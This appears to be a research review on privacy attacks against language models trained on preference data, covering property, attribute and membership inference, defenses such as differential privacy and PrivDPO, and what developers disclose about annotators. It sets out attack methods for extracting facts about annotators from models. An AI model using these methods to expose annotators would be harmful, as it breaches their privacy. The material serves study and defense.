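The table gives the average error in percentage points over the three proportions. Answering "50%" every time would give an average error of 13.3.

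| Base model | Learned whole conversation: continuations | Learned whole conversation: shadow models | Learned answers only: continuations | Learned answers only: shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Pythia | 3.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 8.8 |

Both attacks worked well on models that had learned to write the patients' questions. On models that had learned only the answers, counting continuations was less accurate than always answering 50%, partly because it was in effect measuring the base model. Before any fine-tuning, 64% of the patients that Llama 1 wrote about were women. After it had learned answers from a set with 30% women, counting continuations gave an estimate of about 67%.

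Medical diagnoses were easier to recover from models trained only on answers, because doctors' answers mention them too. With Llama 3, the estimated share of conversations about digestive disorders was off by 1.8 points (the true share was 12.7%), but the estimate for childbirth was off by 7.7 points (the true share was 10.6%). Llama 3 had hardly ever written about childbirth before fine-tuning, possibly because its earlier safety training discouraged the subject.

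### Training a model to hide the proportion

A year later, the same group tested a defense in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026). They built preference pairs to change the share of women in the model's output. If the model wrote about too many women, they marked texts about men as preferred, and the reverse if it wrote about too few. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO, aiming for an even split. They also tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a reward for texts that moved the share towards 50%. They didn't test whether ordinary preference training hides the make-up of earlier training data, though the title could suggest that it does.

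The table shows the results for Llama 1 models that had learned whole conversations, with errors again in percentage points.

| Defense | Error when counting continuations | Error with shadow models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 |

The defenses made counting continuations useless, with almost no change in the quality of the medical answers. They only partly worked against the shadow models, whose errors remained well below 13. Some word frequencies still revealed the proportion. On new prompts, for example, the frequency of "her" tracked the share of women in the training data almost as closely as before. An investigator who knew about the defense might get more accurate estimates by applying it to her shadow models.

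Stock and colleagues found a similar problem with property unlearning, a defense that adjusts a network until one particular classifier can no longer detect the property from its weights. Other classifiers still could, apparently because they relied on different parts of the network.

Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, proposes training a model to treat groups equally. On a dataset of American incomes, this cut the gap in accuracy that an attacker could exploit from about 15% to under 4%. Naidu also offers a proof that the adversary's advantage cannot exceed

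$$\Delta_{\text{EO}} \cdot W,$$

where $\Delta_{\text{EO}}$ measures how differently the model treats people from two groups who have the same true outcome, and $W$ measures how much the groups' shares differ between the two candidate training sets. A perfectly fair model would then leak nothing.

This can't hold for every attack. The proof compares how one model treats two populations, while in the game an investigator must distinguish models trained on two populations. Suppose a reward model trained by a mostly female pool picks the warm reply 52% of the time, and one trained by a mostly male pool picks it 48% of the time. Even if each model treats male and female users identically, so that $\Delta_{\text{EO}}$ is zero, an investigator could still tell the models apart.

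These defenses also matter to auditors, because a developer could add preference pairs that make a reward model's probe results look like those of a balanced pool. In their 2026 paper, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could hide demographic biases that ought to be visible.

### From patients to annotators

Nobody appears to have published an attack that estimates the make-up of an annotator pool from a trained reward model. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) attacks models trained on preference data, but it tests whether particular records were in that data. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the two PropInfer attacks were the only property inference attacks shown to work on language models.

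The methods would need different kinds of access, and one of them would not work directly.

| Attack | Access to the target | What else the investigator needs | Use on a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting continuations | Sending prompts | A way to label the outputs | Not directly, because a reward model does not write text |
| Shadow models compared by outputs | Sending inputs | The base model, training method, dataset size and matching auxiliary data | Compare scores on a probe |
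| Shadow models compared by weights | A full copy of the model | The same | Possible for models that anyone can download |

A more basic difference is that PropInfer recovers traits that appear in the training text, such as a patient's gender, whereas an annotator's gender usually doesn't appear in either of the replies she compares. Naidu summarizes work by Hartmann and colleagues that traces leakage to three sources: what a model learns about the labels that go with given inputs, the model's mistaken assumptions, and the limited amount of training data. An annotator's traits would leak mainly through the first, because different people would label the same pair of replies differently.

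Annotators' traits can also affect the text when annotators write their own prompts, as in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics and found that the topics varied with background. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel. Participants' ratings also influenced the text, since each conversation continued with the chatbot they had rated highest.

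But prompts are a weak clue to the demographics of the people who write them. Kirk and colleagues found that 84% of small clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. One cluster of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. A reward model also learns to score replies rather than write prompts, which makes it more like the PropInfer models that learned only the doctors' answers, and those revealed much less about the patients.

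### How many labels it takes

Suppose that women pick the warmer of two replies 55% of the time and men 45%, the same difference of 0.10 as between groups A and B in the earlier examples. A pool with 30% women then picks the warmer reply 48% of the time and a pool with 70% women picks it 52% of the time, a difference of only 0.04.

When a rate is close to one half, the standard error of an estimate from $n$ independent labels is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. For a standard error of 0.02, we need

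$$n = \left(\frac{0.5}{0.02}\right)^2 = 625$$

labels on that question. The two pools are then two standard errors apart. An investigator who could see the labels and used 50% as her cutoff would identify the pool correctly 84% of the time. With 2,500 labels, she would be right about 98% of the time.

Smaller differences between groups require many more labels. Ali and colleagues found a 5-point difference between men and women on toxicity. With a difference that size, the two pools differ by 0.02, and telling them apart with even 84% accuracy takes 2,500 labels.

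Repeated labels from the same person also add less information than labels from different people, because people have consistent habits. If individual rates vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier example, differences between people in the same group account for about 9% of the variation in labels. If 31 people then give 20 labels each, their 620 labels carry as much information as about 230 labels from different people.

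The 625 labels can come from different pairs of replies, since any pair in which one reply is warmer can provide evidence about the same tendency. But most pairs in a dataset may not differ in warmth. If only one in ten does, the developer needs 6,250 pairs to obtain 625 useful labels.

These figures describe the labels, and an investigator with only the reward model must also account for variation between training runs. A change from 48% to 52% shifts the score gap between the two replies by only 0.16. If two models trained on the same labels often differ by that much on a pair, she would have to average over many pairs.

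### A proposed test with PRISM

PRISM records who made each choice, so researchers could use it to test whether property inference can estimate the make-up of a training pool. Nobody appears to have run this proposed test.

The census-matched American and British samples are the best place to start. Each has 300 people, as *PRISM-X* (2026) notes, although Kirk and colleagues report that some imbalance remained. The test would have five steps:

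1. Divide the participants at random into two halves, one for shadow models and the other for target models.
2. From each half, draw many pools of 100 people with 30%, 50% or 70% women. Keep age, ethnicity, country and the number of pairs per person as similar as possible across the pools.
3. Train a reward model on each pool's choices, always with the same base model and settings.
4. Score a fixed probe of new reply pairs with every shadow model, and fit a regression that predicts the share of women from the score gaps.
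5. Apply the regression to the target models and compare its estimates with the true shares.

The two halves should have no annotators in common, because Orlikowski and colleagues found that language models learn the habits of particular annotators far more easily than those of demographic groups. If the same women appeared in both halves, the regression could succeed by using their individual habits. Pools drawn from the same half would still share many members, so the researchers should repeat the whole test with several different splits.

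To count as a success, the estimates would have to be more accurate than always answering 50%, which gives an average error of 13.3 points, the same as in PropInfer. They should also be more accurate than the estimates from a control in which the researchers shuffle the participants' recorded genders before drawing the pools. If the method did equally well on shuffled genders, it would be detecting something other than gender.

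The sample is barely large enough for a test. PRISM has about 42 preference pairs per person, so 100 people supply about 4,200. If one pair in ten differs in warmth, 420 of the labels are useful. Because each person gives several of these, they are equivalent to about 325 independent labels. With a 0.10 difference in taste for warmth, even someone who saw the labels could tell the 30% pool from the 70% pool only 76% of the time. Using four unrelated tendencies of the same size would raise that to about 93%. A failure would therefore be hard to interpret, since a commercial dataset could be many times larger.

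Even if the method recovered the share of women in the pool, it might have inferred this from the prompts rather than the labels. To check, the researchers could have a single language model relabel every pair and then repeat the test. The labels would then no longer depend on who the participants were, so if the method could still recover the share of women, the information must have come from the prompts and replies.

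Testing the labels alone requires a dataset in which everyone judges the same material. Ali and colleagues drew the replies for all their raters from one set of 1,761, but their dataset has only 5,475 toxicity ratings. A pool with 70% women, drawn from half of the raters, would have at most about 2,000 ratings, fewer than the 2,500 needed for 84% accuracy with a 5-point difference. Women and men also had the same level of agreement within their own group about toxicity, 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Community Alignment's shared prompts, each with choices from at least ten people, offer another way to test the labels alone.

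### Matching the target model

In the proposed test, the shadow and target models differ only in their annotators. An investigator examining a company's reward model would have to build shadow models that match it this closely. PropInfer's shadow-model attack assumes that she knows the base model, fine-tuning method, instruction template and dataset size, and that her auxiliary data differ from the target's only in the proportion she wants to estimate.

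Huang and colleagues tested the effect of using the wrong base model by attacking targets built on Llama 1 with shadow models built on Llama 3. This made little difference for targets that had learned whole conversations. For targets that had learned only answers, the error rose from about 7 percentage points to about 20 when the true share was 30% or 70%, which is the same error an investigator would make by always answering 50%.

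Reward models are probably at least as sensitive to the base model. In the warmth example, a score gap of only 0.16 separates a pool with 30% women from one with 70%. If the target's base model favored warm replies by 0.16 more than the shadow models' base did, and the difference survived training, a mostly male pool would look mostly female. Developers of open reward models usually name the base model, but companies that keep their reward models private may not.

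The prompts, replies and annotator instructions used for the shadow models also have to match the target's. Shadow models trained on PRISM's conversations about values and controversies might show how men's and women's choices differ on those subjects. They would be little help in estimating the make-up of the pool behind a target trained on requests for computer code, where the differences could be smaller or reversed.

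Computing power is a smaller obstacle than the expense of finding people whose traits are known and paying them to judge the right kind of material. Huang and colleagues (2026) report that fine-tuning a model on 6,500 conversations took two to three hours on two graphics cards. At that rate, 35 shadow models would take three to four days.

Some developers, including Anthropic, have published the preference pairs and labels but not who made each choice. In that case, an investigator could ask people of known gender to judge the same pairs under the same instructions, then compare their choices with the published labels. She would not need the reward model, so she would avoid the errors that come from training it.

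## Inferring facts about individual annotators, and protecting them

Property inference concerns a whole annotator pool, but an attacker might want to learn about one of its members. Even a single label can be sensitive. In *SoK*, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) give the example of an annotator whose rating of the truthfulness of the statement "Taiwan is a sovereign country" may reveal her politics.

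The risk is greater in small pools. Hartmann and colleagues say that fewer than 20 people labelled data for Meta's Llama 2, and note that developers sometimes thank annotators by name. If 20 people share the labelling equally, each supplies 5% of the labels, compared with about 0.03% for the median annotator in Community Alignment. In 2023, Hartmann and colleagues found no research on whether models memorize data from this stage of training, but researchers have since begun to test this.

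### Attribute inference and its baseline

Attribute inference began in medicine. As *Robust Privacy* (2026) recounts, Fredrikson and colleagues studied a model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from facts that include genetic markers. An attacker who knows everything about a patient except one genetic marker can try each possible value in the model and see which best fits the patient's actual dose, taking into account how common each value is.

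According to *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024), the attack was 22% more accurate than guessing from how common each marker is, but only 3% more accurate on patients in the model's training data than on patients it had never seen. Most of the gain came from the general link between genes and doses, which would have exposed a patient whether or not she took part.

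In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) argue that an attribute inference attack shows that a model leaks something only if it beats imputation by someone who doesn't have the model. Statisticians have long used imputation to fill in missing survey answers from the answers of similar people. Jayaraman and Evans found that several published attacks failed this test, and some did worse than always guessing the most common value.

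They also developed a stronger attack based on which of a network's neurons respond to the sensitive trait. They trained a network on 50,000 Texas hospital records, then tried to pick out the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 of those records. About 28% of all patients were Hispanic. The table shows how many of the 100 choices were correct, depending on how many other complete records the attacker had.

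| What the attacker used | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Records and the model's outputs | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Records and the model's neurons | 64% | 51% | 50% |

Access to the model's neurons barely helped an attacker who had 5,000 records, but it doubled the accuracy of one who had only 50, because the network had learned patterns that don't show up in so few records. This doesn't prove that the model had memorized particular patients. Still, some patients were exposed even to the attacker with 5,000 records. The neurons strongly suggested that about 76 patients were Hispanic when imputation had suggested otherwise, and about 39 of those patients were in fact Hispanic.

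The same baseline applies to annotators. Suppose an attacker knows an annotator's age and country, and surveys show that 60% of such people are religious. Guessing "religious" is then right 60% of the time without any model. Suppose also that religious people choose a spiritual reply over a secular one 70% of the time, and other people 40% of the time. If the attacker learns which reply she chose and guesses her religion accordingly, the guess is right with probability

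$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.66.$$

The annotator's label raised the attacker's accuracy by only 6 points, from 60% to 66%, so comparing 66% with a coin flip overstates how much the label revealed.

A reward model would rarely reveal her choice with certainty. If the attacker can recover it only 80% of the time, religious annotators will appear to choose the spiritual reply 62% of the time and others 44%. When she appears to have chosen the secular reply, the chance that she is religious is still

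$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.38}{0.6 \times 0.38 + 0.4 \times 0.56} \approx 50.4\%.$$

The attacker's best guess is therefore "religious" whatever the model shows, and accuracy falls back to 60%. Even an attack that recovers four labels in five does not improve the guess about her religion. Several labels on related questions could still change it. If the attacker has no survey, a reward model that strongly favors spiritual replies may be the best available evidence about the pool, much as the network was for the attacker with 50 hospital records.

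### Detecting whether a pair was in the training data

An attacker can recover an annotator's choice only if the model retains some trace of it. Membership inference looks for such traces. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* introduced a test designed for preference pairs. It compares the finished chatbot $\pi$ with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same chatbot before preference training:

$$\Delta\rho = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

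Training on a pair tends to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, so a large $\Delta\rho$ suggests the pair was in the training data. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a random training pair scores higher than a random pair from outside the training data.

| Chatbot | Dataset | Trained with DPO | Trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Stack Exchange | 0.93 | 0.52 |
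| GPT-2 | Stack Exchange | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B | IMDB | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 | IMDB | 0.77 | 0.55 |

In proximal policy optimization (PPO), unlike DPO, only the reward model is trained on the preference pairs. On Stack Exchange, the Mistral chatbot trained with PPO was harder to attack than the one trained with DPO and no worse at the task, since it earned a higher average reward.

The researchers attacked the chatbots, not the reward models behind them, so these results don't show that reward models are safe. A reward model learns directly from the preference pairs, as a DPO chatbot does. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models memorize some choices, which suggests a published reward model could be vulnerable too.

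The two datasets differ in how predictable the labels are. In the IMDB data, the preferred reply is the more positive one. Mistral distinguished preferred from rejected replies over 90% of the time after training on a fifth of the data, so memorizing pairs would have helped little. On Stack Exchange, the preferred answer is the one with more votes, which is harder to predict. By the same logic, an annotator with unusual tastes may be easier to detect than one who agrees with the majority. Neither dataset used paid annotators, so the size of the effect for them is uncertain.

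Keeping the reference model secret offers limited protection. When the researchers attacked one size of OpenLLaMA using the other size as the reference, the AUC on Stack Exchange was still 0.86 to 0.88.

A weak test on one pair can also become a strong test for a person. Suppose an attacker already has all 67 of an annotator's choices and wants to know whether a developer trained on them. If the scores follow bell curves and each pair provides independent evidence, an AUC of 0.556 per pair, as for Mistral on IMDB, becomes

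$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{67}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.556)\big) \approx 0.88$$

for the whole set.

Membership inference assumes that the attacker already knows the label. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, instead tested whether an attacker could guess an unknown label by checking which reply the model favored. They measured how much training improved these guesses on training pairs, and subtracted the improvement on new pairs. After one pass through the data, the difference for DPO was 9.8 percentage points on Anthropic's dataset, 9.6 on UltraFeedback and 7.4 on a set of Reddit summaries. This difference comes from the labels' presence in the training data, so a defense should remove it.

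*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) refines the membership test by using the average log-probability per token, which should keep long replies from dominating the score. However, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Really is a Member?* that someone who plants misleading text in the training data can make membership tests for language models do much worse than random guessing. An annotator who wanted to prove that a company had used her labels would therefore need more evidence than such a test.

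### Reward models with a vector for each person

Pooling gives annotators some protection because other people's choices dilute theirs. Some reward models instead learn a list of numbers, or vector, for each user so that they can predict what that person prefers. In a simple version, the score for user $u$ is

$$r_u(x, y) = w_u \cdot \varphi(x, y),$$

where $\varphi$ lists features of the reply and $w_u$ holds the weight that this user puts on each one. Everyone's data can help the model learn the features, but $w_u$ mainly reflects one person's choices. The separate weights that Movva and colleagues estimated for each annotator's taste in paragraphs are a version with a single feature.

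Keeping the vectors secret may not be enough, because the scores can reveal them. The gap between two replies' scores is $w_u \cdot (\varphi(x, A) - \varphi(x, B))$, which gives a linear equation in the weights. If there are eight weights and the attacker knows the features, the scores for eight pairs with linearly independent feature differences determine all the weights. On a pooled reward model, the same calculation would yield only one set of weights for everyone. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) uses the term "behavioral leakage" for cases like this, in which a system's personalized behavior reveals private information to others.

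The weights learned for an annotator reveal their preferences, but not necessarily their demographics. A single tendency is a weak clue to the annotator's group. A detailed vector can combine many such clues, but the annotator vectors learned by Jaggi and colleagues' model did not separate by demographic group.

Direct tests of this risk in reward models are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from recommender systems, which also learn vectors from people's choices. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites earlier studies in which such vectors leaked users' private attributes. *InferPriv* (2026) tested personalized chatbots, giving five language models access to a user's profile for routine communication tasks. Their replies exposed private attributes more often through inference than through direct disclosure, by an average of 16.8 percentage points.

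Such results also need a baseline. In a test of another personalized system, *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) reports that an attacker could infer users' attributes 55% of the time from the users' queries alone, and that seeing the system's responses helped little.

### Protecting records and labels

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an attacker sees. A training procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of possible results $O$,

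$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. The standard method limits how much each example can change the model at each training step, then adds noise to all the model's parameters.

This makes preference training slower and less accurate. Jiang and colleagues used the method to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Anthropic's dataset with $\varepsilon = 16$, which is a weak guarantee, since $e^{16}$ is about 8.9 million. Even so, the model ranked only 55% of new pairs correctly, compared with about 64% without protection, and training took six times as long.

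A weak privacy guarantee may not stop attacks either. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that differentially private fine-tuning didn't sufficiently reduce membership inference. Training on artificial preference pairs generated under differential privacy brought the attack close to random guessing.

Often the prompts are public and chatbots wrote the replies, so only the annotator's choice is private. Jiang and colleagues define "preference privacy" for this situation. It applies the same kind of limit, with $\delta = 0$, to two datasets that differ only in which reply one label marks as preferred. Seeing the trained model can then change an attacker's odds about that label by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker who starts with even odds can become at most 73% sure of the label.

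The simplest way to do this is randomized response, which flips some labels before training. At $\varepsilon = 1$, it keeps each label with probability $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$ and reverses it otherwise. This weakens every preference the model learns. If 82% of annotators prefer a reply, only about 65% of the randomized labels favor it, and the score gap shrinks from 1.5 to 0.6.

Jiang and colleagues' method, PrivDPO, avoids this shrinkage. During DPO, a pair can only push the model's parameters back or forth along a single line, which depends on the two replies. The label determines the direction and strength of the push. If the push for the recorded label has strength $\psi$, a number between 0 and 1, then reversing the label changes it to $\psi - 1$. PrivDPO replaces $\psi$ with a random value:

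$$\tilde\psi = \begin{cases} \psi + c & \text{with probability } \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} \\ \psi - 1 - c & \text{with probability } \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} \end{cases} \qquad c = \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\psi = 0.30$, the push is 0.88 with probability 73% and −1.28 with probability 27%. The opposite label would produce the same two values with the probabilities swapped, so seeing one value reveals little about the label. The average push is still 0.30, so the noise tends to cancel over many pairs.

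The table shows how often the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked new pairs from Anthropic's dataset correctly.

| Method | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized response | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| PrivDPO | 59.4% | 63.6% |

Ordinary DPO achieved 64.8%. PrivDPO's loss of accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$ is small but uncertain, because most of these results come from a single training run and accuracy varied by about one point between runs. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected replies differed more, at 0.39 for ordinary DPO, 0.32 for PrivDPO and 0.11 for randomized response. PrivDPO also reduced the attacker's 9.8-point advantage on Anthropic's dataset to 0.01 points at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

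The method should also work with ordinary reward models, because their Bradley–Terry loss has the same form as the DPO loss, but Jiang and colleagues tested it only with DPO.

The guarantee covers one label, but the median annotator in Community Alignment supplied 67. Reversing all of them could change the odds by a factor of $e^{67}$ at $\varepsilon = 1$, which is no protection in practice. Randomized response could protect the whole set at $\varepsilon = 1$ by giving each label a 67th of the privacy budget, but it would then keep each label unchanged with probability 50.4%, close to chance. Jiang and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work. Their method also doesn't hide the prompts, which matters in datasets like PRISM, where participants wrote their own.

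### Adding noise when choosing replies

Developers can also add privacy after training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a chatbot writes $n$ replies and the system returns the one with the highest reward. An attacker who sends many carefully chosen prompts could notice small shifts in which replies the system returns, and infer whether a particular pair was in the reward model's training data.

Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, add random noise to each reward before the system picks a winner. The noise comes from a Gumbel distribution with scale

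$$\sigma = \frac{2\Delta}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\Delta$ is the most that one person's data can change any score. This gives each returned reply $\varepsilon$-differential privacy. It also makes the system pick replies with probability proportional to $e^{r/\sigma}$, so the noise limits the effect of reward errors much as the penalty $\tau$ does in reinforcement learning.

Because some noise is useful anyway, privacy can require no extra noise when $\varepsilon$ is above a certain threshold. In an example with a typical reward error of 0.35 and $\Delta = 0.1$, the threshold is about 0.8. But the threshold depends on how well the chatbot's replies cover the best possible ones, which a developer can't measure. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a second method that sets the noise separately from the protection against reward errors.

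They tested this second method with four reward models. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it kept 84 to 98% of the non-private version's accuracy gain over the plain chatbot. On math and chemistry questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, it kept 59 to 83%, with wide margins of error. All these questions have correct answers, so the method could keep a different share of the gain on replies that depend on taste or values.

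Every reply uses up some of the privacy budget, so the system eventually has to stop answering or accept weaker protection. The guarantee also requires a known limit on $\Delta$, which ordinary neural network training doesn't provide. It protects annotators only from people who see just the chosen replies, because anyone who can download the reward model can read its scores without the noise.

### Why the make-up of the pool remains visible

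Differential privacy hides one person by making her hard to distinguish from a replacement, but a large pool's average barely depends on any one person. Suppose 1,000 annotators contribute equally to the rate at which the pool picks warm replies. Replacing one of them changes that rate by at most 0.001, so noise of about that size protects her at $\varepsilon = 1$. In the earlier example, the rates for pools with 30% and 70% women differed by 0.04, about 40 times the noise scale.

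The definition allows this. Changing a pool of 1,000 from 30% to 70% women requires replacing 400 people, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the limit for 400 replacements is a factor of $e^{400}$.

Randomizing every label makes the pool's make-up harder to infer but doesn't hide it. At $\varepsilon = 1$, flipping labels shrinks the difference between the two pools from 0.04 to about 0.018. Telling them apart with 84% accuracy then takes about 2,900 labels instead of 625, which a commercial dataset can easily supply. Hartmann and colleagues note that differential privacy can even make property inference easier. They also suggest recruiting more annotators, so that a model is less likely to memorize any one person's labels. But a larger pool gives a more precise average, which makes its make-up easier to estimate.

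Facts about a pool can expose its members. If a reward model reveals that 90% of its annotators were religious, and the developer has thanked them by name, anyone can guess that a person on the list is religious and be right nine times out of ten. Deleting that person's labels would hardly help, because the other annotators' labels would still reveal the pattern. Similarly, when Jayaraman and Evans removed the most exposed patients from the hospital data and retrained the network, their attack worked about as well as before. Differentially private training did not solve the problem either.

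## Auditing where a model's values came from

Some developers have surveyed their annotators, and a few have released enough of their training process for outsiders to follow how a model's values changed. Where such records exist, an auditor will usually get better evidence from them than from probing the finished reward model.

### What developers have disclosed

Several companies described their annotators between 2020 and 2022. OpenAI surveyed the people who compared summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and the annotators for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Anthropic surveyed the workers who tried to provoke harmful replies from its chatbots in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), and Google described the raters for its own chatbot in *LaMDA* (2022).

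| Pool | Who answered | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries | 21 labelers | 30% Filipino |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 19 of about 40 contractors | 53% Southeast Asian, 32% White, 74% under 35 |
| Anthropic, red team | 115 of 324 workers | 47% men, about 80% White |
| Google, US safety raters | Number not given | 77% with a college degree or higher |

It is easy to read too much into these surveys. The InstructGPT percentages for nationality match 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) puts Filipinos and Bangladeshis at 50% of all OpenAI's crowd workers, probably based on this survey, but the survey supports only 8 people out of 18. If OpenAI had exactly 40 contractors, the true share could be anywhere from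 20%, if none of the other 22 came from those countries, to 75%, if all of them did.

A survey also counts each worker once, regardless of how many of the reward model's training labels that worker supplied. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes about 30 regular workers at Anthropic, roughly half from the freelance website Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80 to 85% of each week's comparisons, partly because their pay rewarded quicker conversations. In the red-team data, about 50 of some 300 workers made about 80% of the attacks. Anthropic collected both demographic surveys anonymously, so its researchers could not link a worker's background to her work.

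The InstructGPT paper explains that the labelers were not the only people who shaped the preferences the model learned. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labeling instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts, and the first customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. OpenAI also chose labelers partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75%. This selection may explain any resemblance between the reward model's preferences and the researchers' own.

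What looks like an annotator's value can come from the labeling instructions. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same people would presumably have produced a different reward model under the later instructions. InstructGPT also hedged too much, and the researchers suspect this was because they had asked labelers to reward humility. Someone probing the model might have attributed the hedging to cautious annotators.

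OpenAI also tested how much a reward model depends on which labelers it is trained on. Its researchers split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by the others. Replacing one set of labelers with another from the same hiring process therefore changed little, so an outsider would have few clues about which set took part. A pool that had not passed the same screening might have differed more.

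Later disclosures tend to be less detailed. *STAR* (2024), a paper on testing chatbots for harmful behavior, notes that very few red-teaming reports document annotator demographics. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model, mentions crowd workers who choose between replies and sets out standards for their pay and safety, but does not describe who they are.

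The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary, issued in July 2025, covers every stage of training, including the alignment stage where developers use preference data. Developers must report on datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, but not on who made the choices in a preference dataset. They must also keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they selected it, which regulators can request but the public can't see. A developer can therefore complete the public summary without disclosing its annotators' age, religion or country.

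### The "delve" case

When AI companies don't disclose who their annotators are, people guess, and the best-known guess concerns the word "delve", which chatbots use far more than most people do. In April 2024, the Guardian journalist Alex Hern suggested in the newsletter *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* that AI companies hire annotators in Africa, and that chatbots got the word from them because words like "delve" are ordinary in Nigerian business English.

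ChatGPT overuses certain words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) had ChatGPT-3.5 write about 10,000 scientific abstracts from summaries of real ones. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in the generated abstracts, compared with about 0.3 in the medical database PubMed. Juzek and Ward identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused, including "intricate" and "underscores", whose use in real abstracts had also jumped between 2020 and 2024.

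The link to Nigeria is much weaker. The best-known report on the subject, a 2023 investigation by Time magazine, described Kenyan workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. The only respondent to the InstructGPT survey with an African nationality was Zimbabwean, although more than half of the contractors did not answer and ChatGPT's annotators may have been different people. Juzek and Ward also searched the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from many countries, and found no variety of English in which the 21 words were especially common.

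But that search could easily have missed a real difference, because most varieties in the collection have only about a million words. In the news text that Juzek and Ward examined, "delve" appears about twice per million words. A sample from a country where people used it twice as often would contain it about four times instead of two, a gap that chance alone often produces.

A rival theory also links chatbots' use of "delve" to Nigerian English, but through the base model's training text rather than through annotators. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025), a blog post, quotes an article that traces the habit to the web pages chatbots learn from, many of which Nigerians wrote. Either theory would explain frequent use of "delve", so counting the word in a chatbot's replies can't show which is right.

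Comparing a base model with its finished version can help trace where the model's values came from. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the same 9,853 abstracts. The base version had only learned to predict text, and the finished version had gone through the rest of Meta's training, including DPO. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base version to 51 in the finished one, and "underscore" from 4 to 125. Of 32 words that other researchers had flagged as typical of AI, 28 were more common in the finished version.

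This suggests that web text is not the whole explanation, at least for Llama. But the finished version had also learned from example replies and safety training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the preference labels. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer text with the words that Llama's later training had promoted. They recruited 400 participants from developing countries where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa, to approximate the workforce AI companies often hire. Each participant chose between pairs of abstracts on the same subject, one with many of these words and one with few. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 52.4% of 4,039 choices favored the abstract with more of the words.

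A preference this small could still matter, since training can amplify it. But it is not evidence that African annotators were responsible, because the experiment had no comparison group from anywhere else. If Americans also chose these abstracts 52.4% of the time, the preference would not indicate where annotators lived. The experiment also did not test "delve", because Juzek and Ward had removed every abstract containing one of their 21 words, which many people now associate with AI. In their earlier study, participants in India had preferred abstracts that did not open with "delve".

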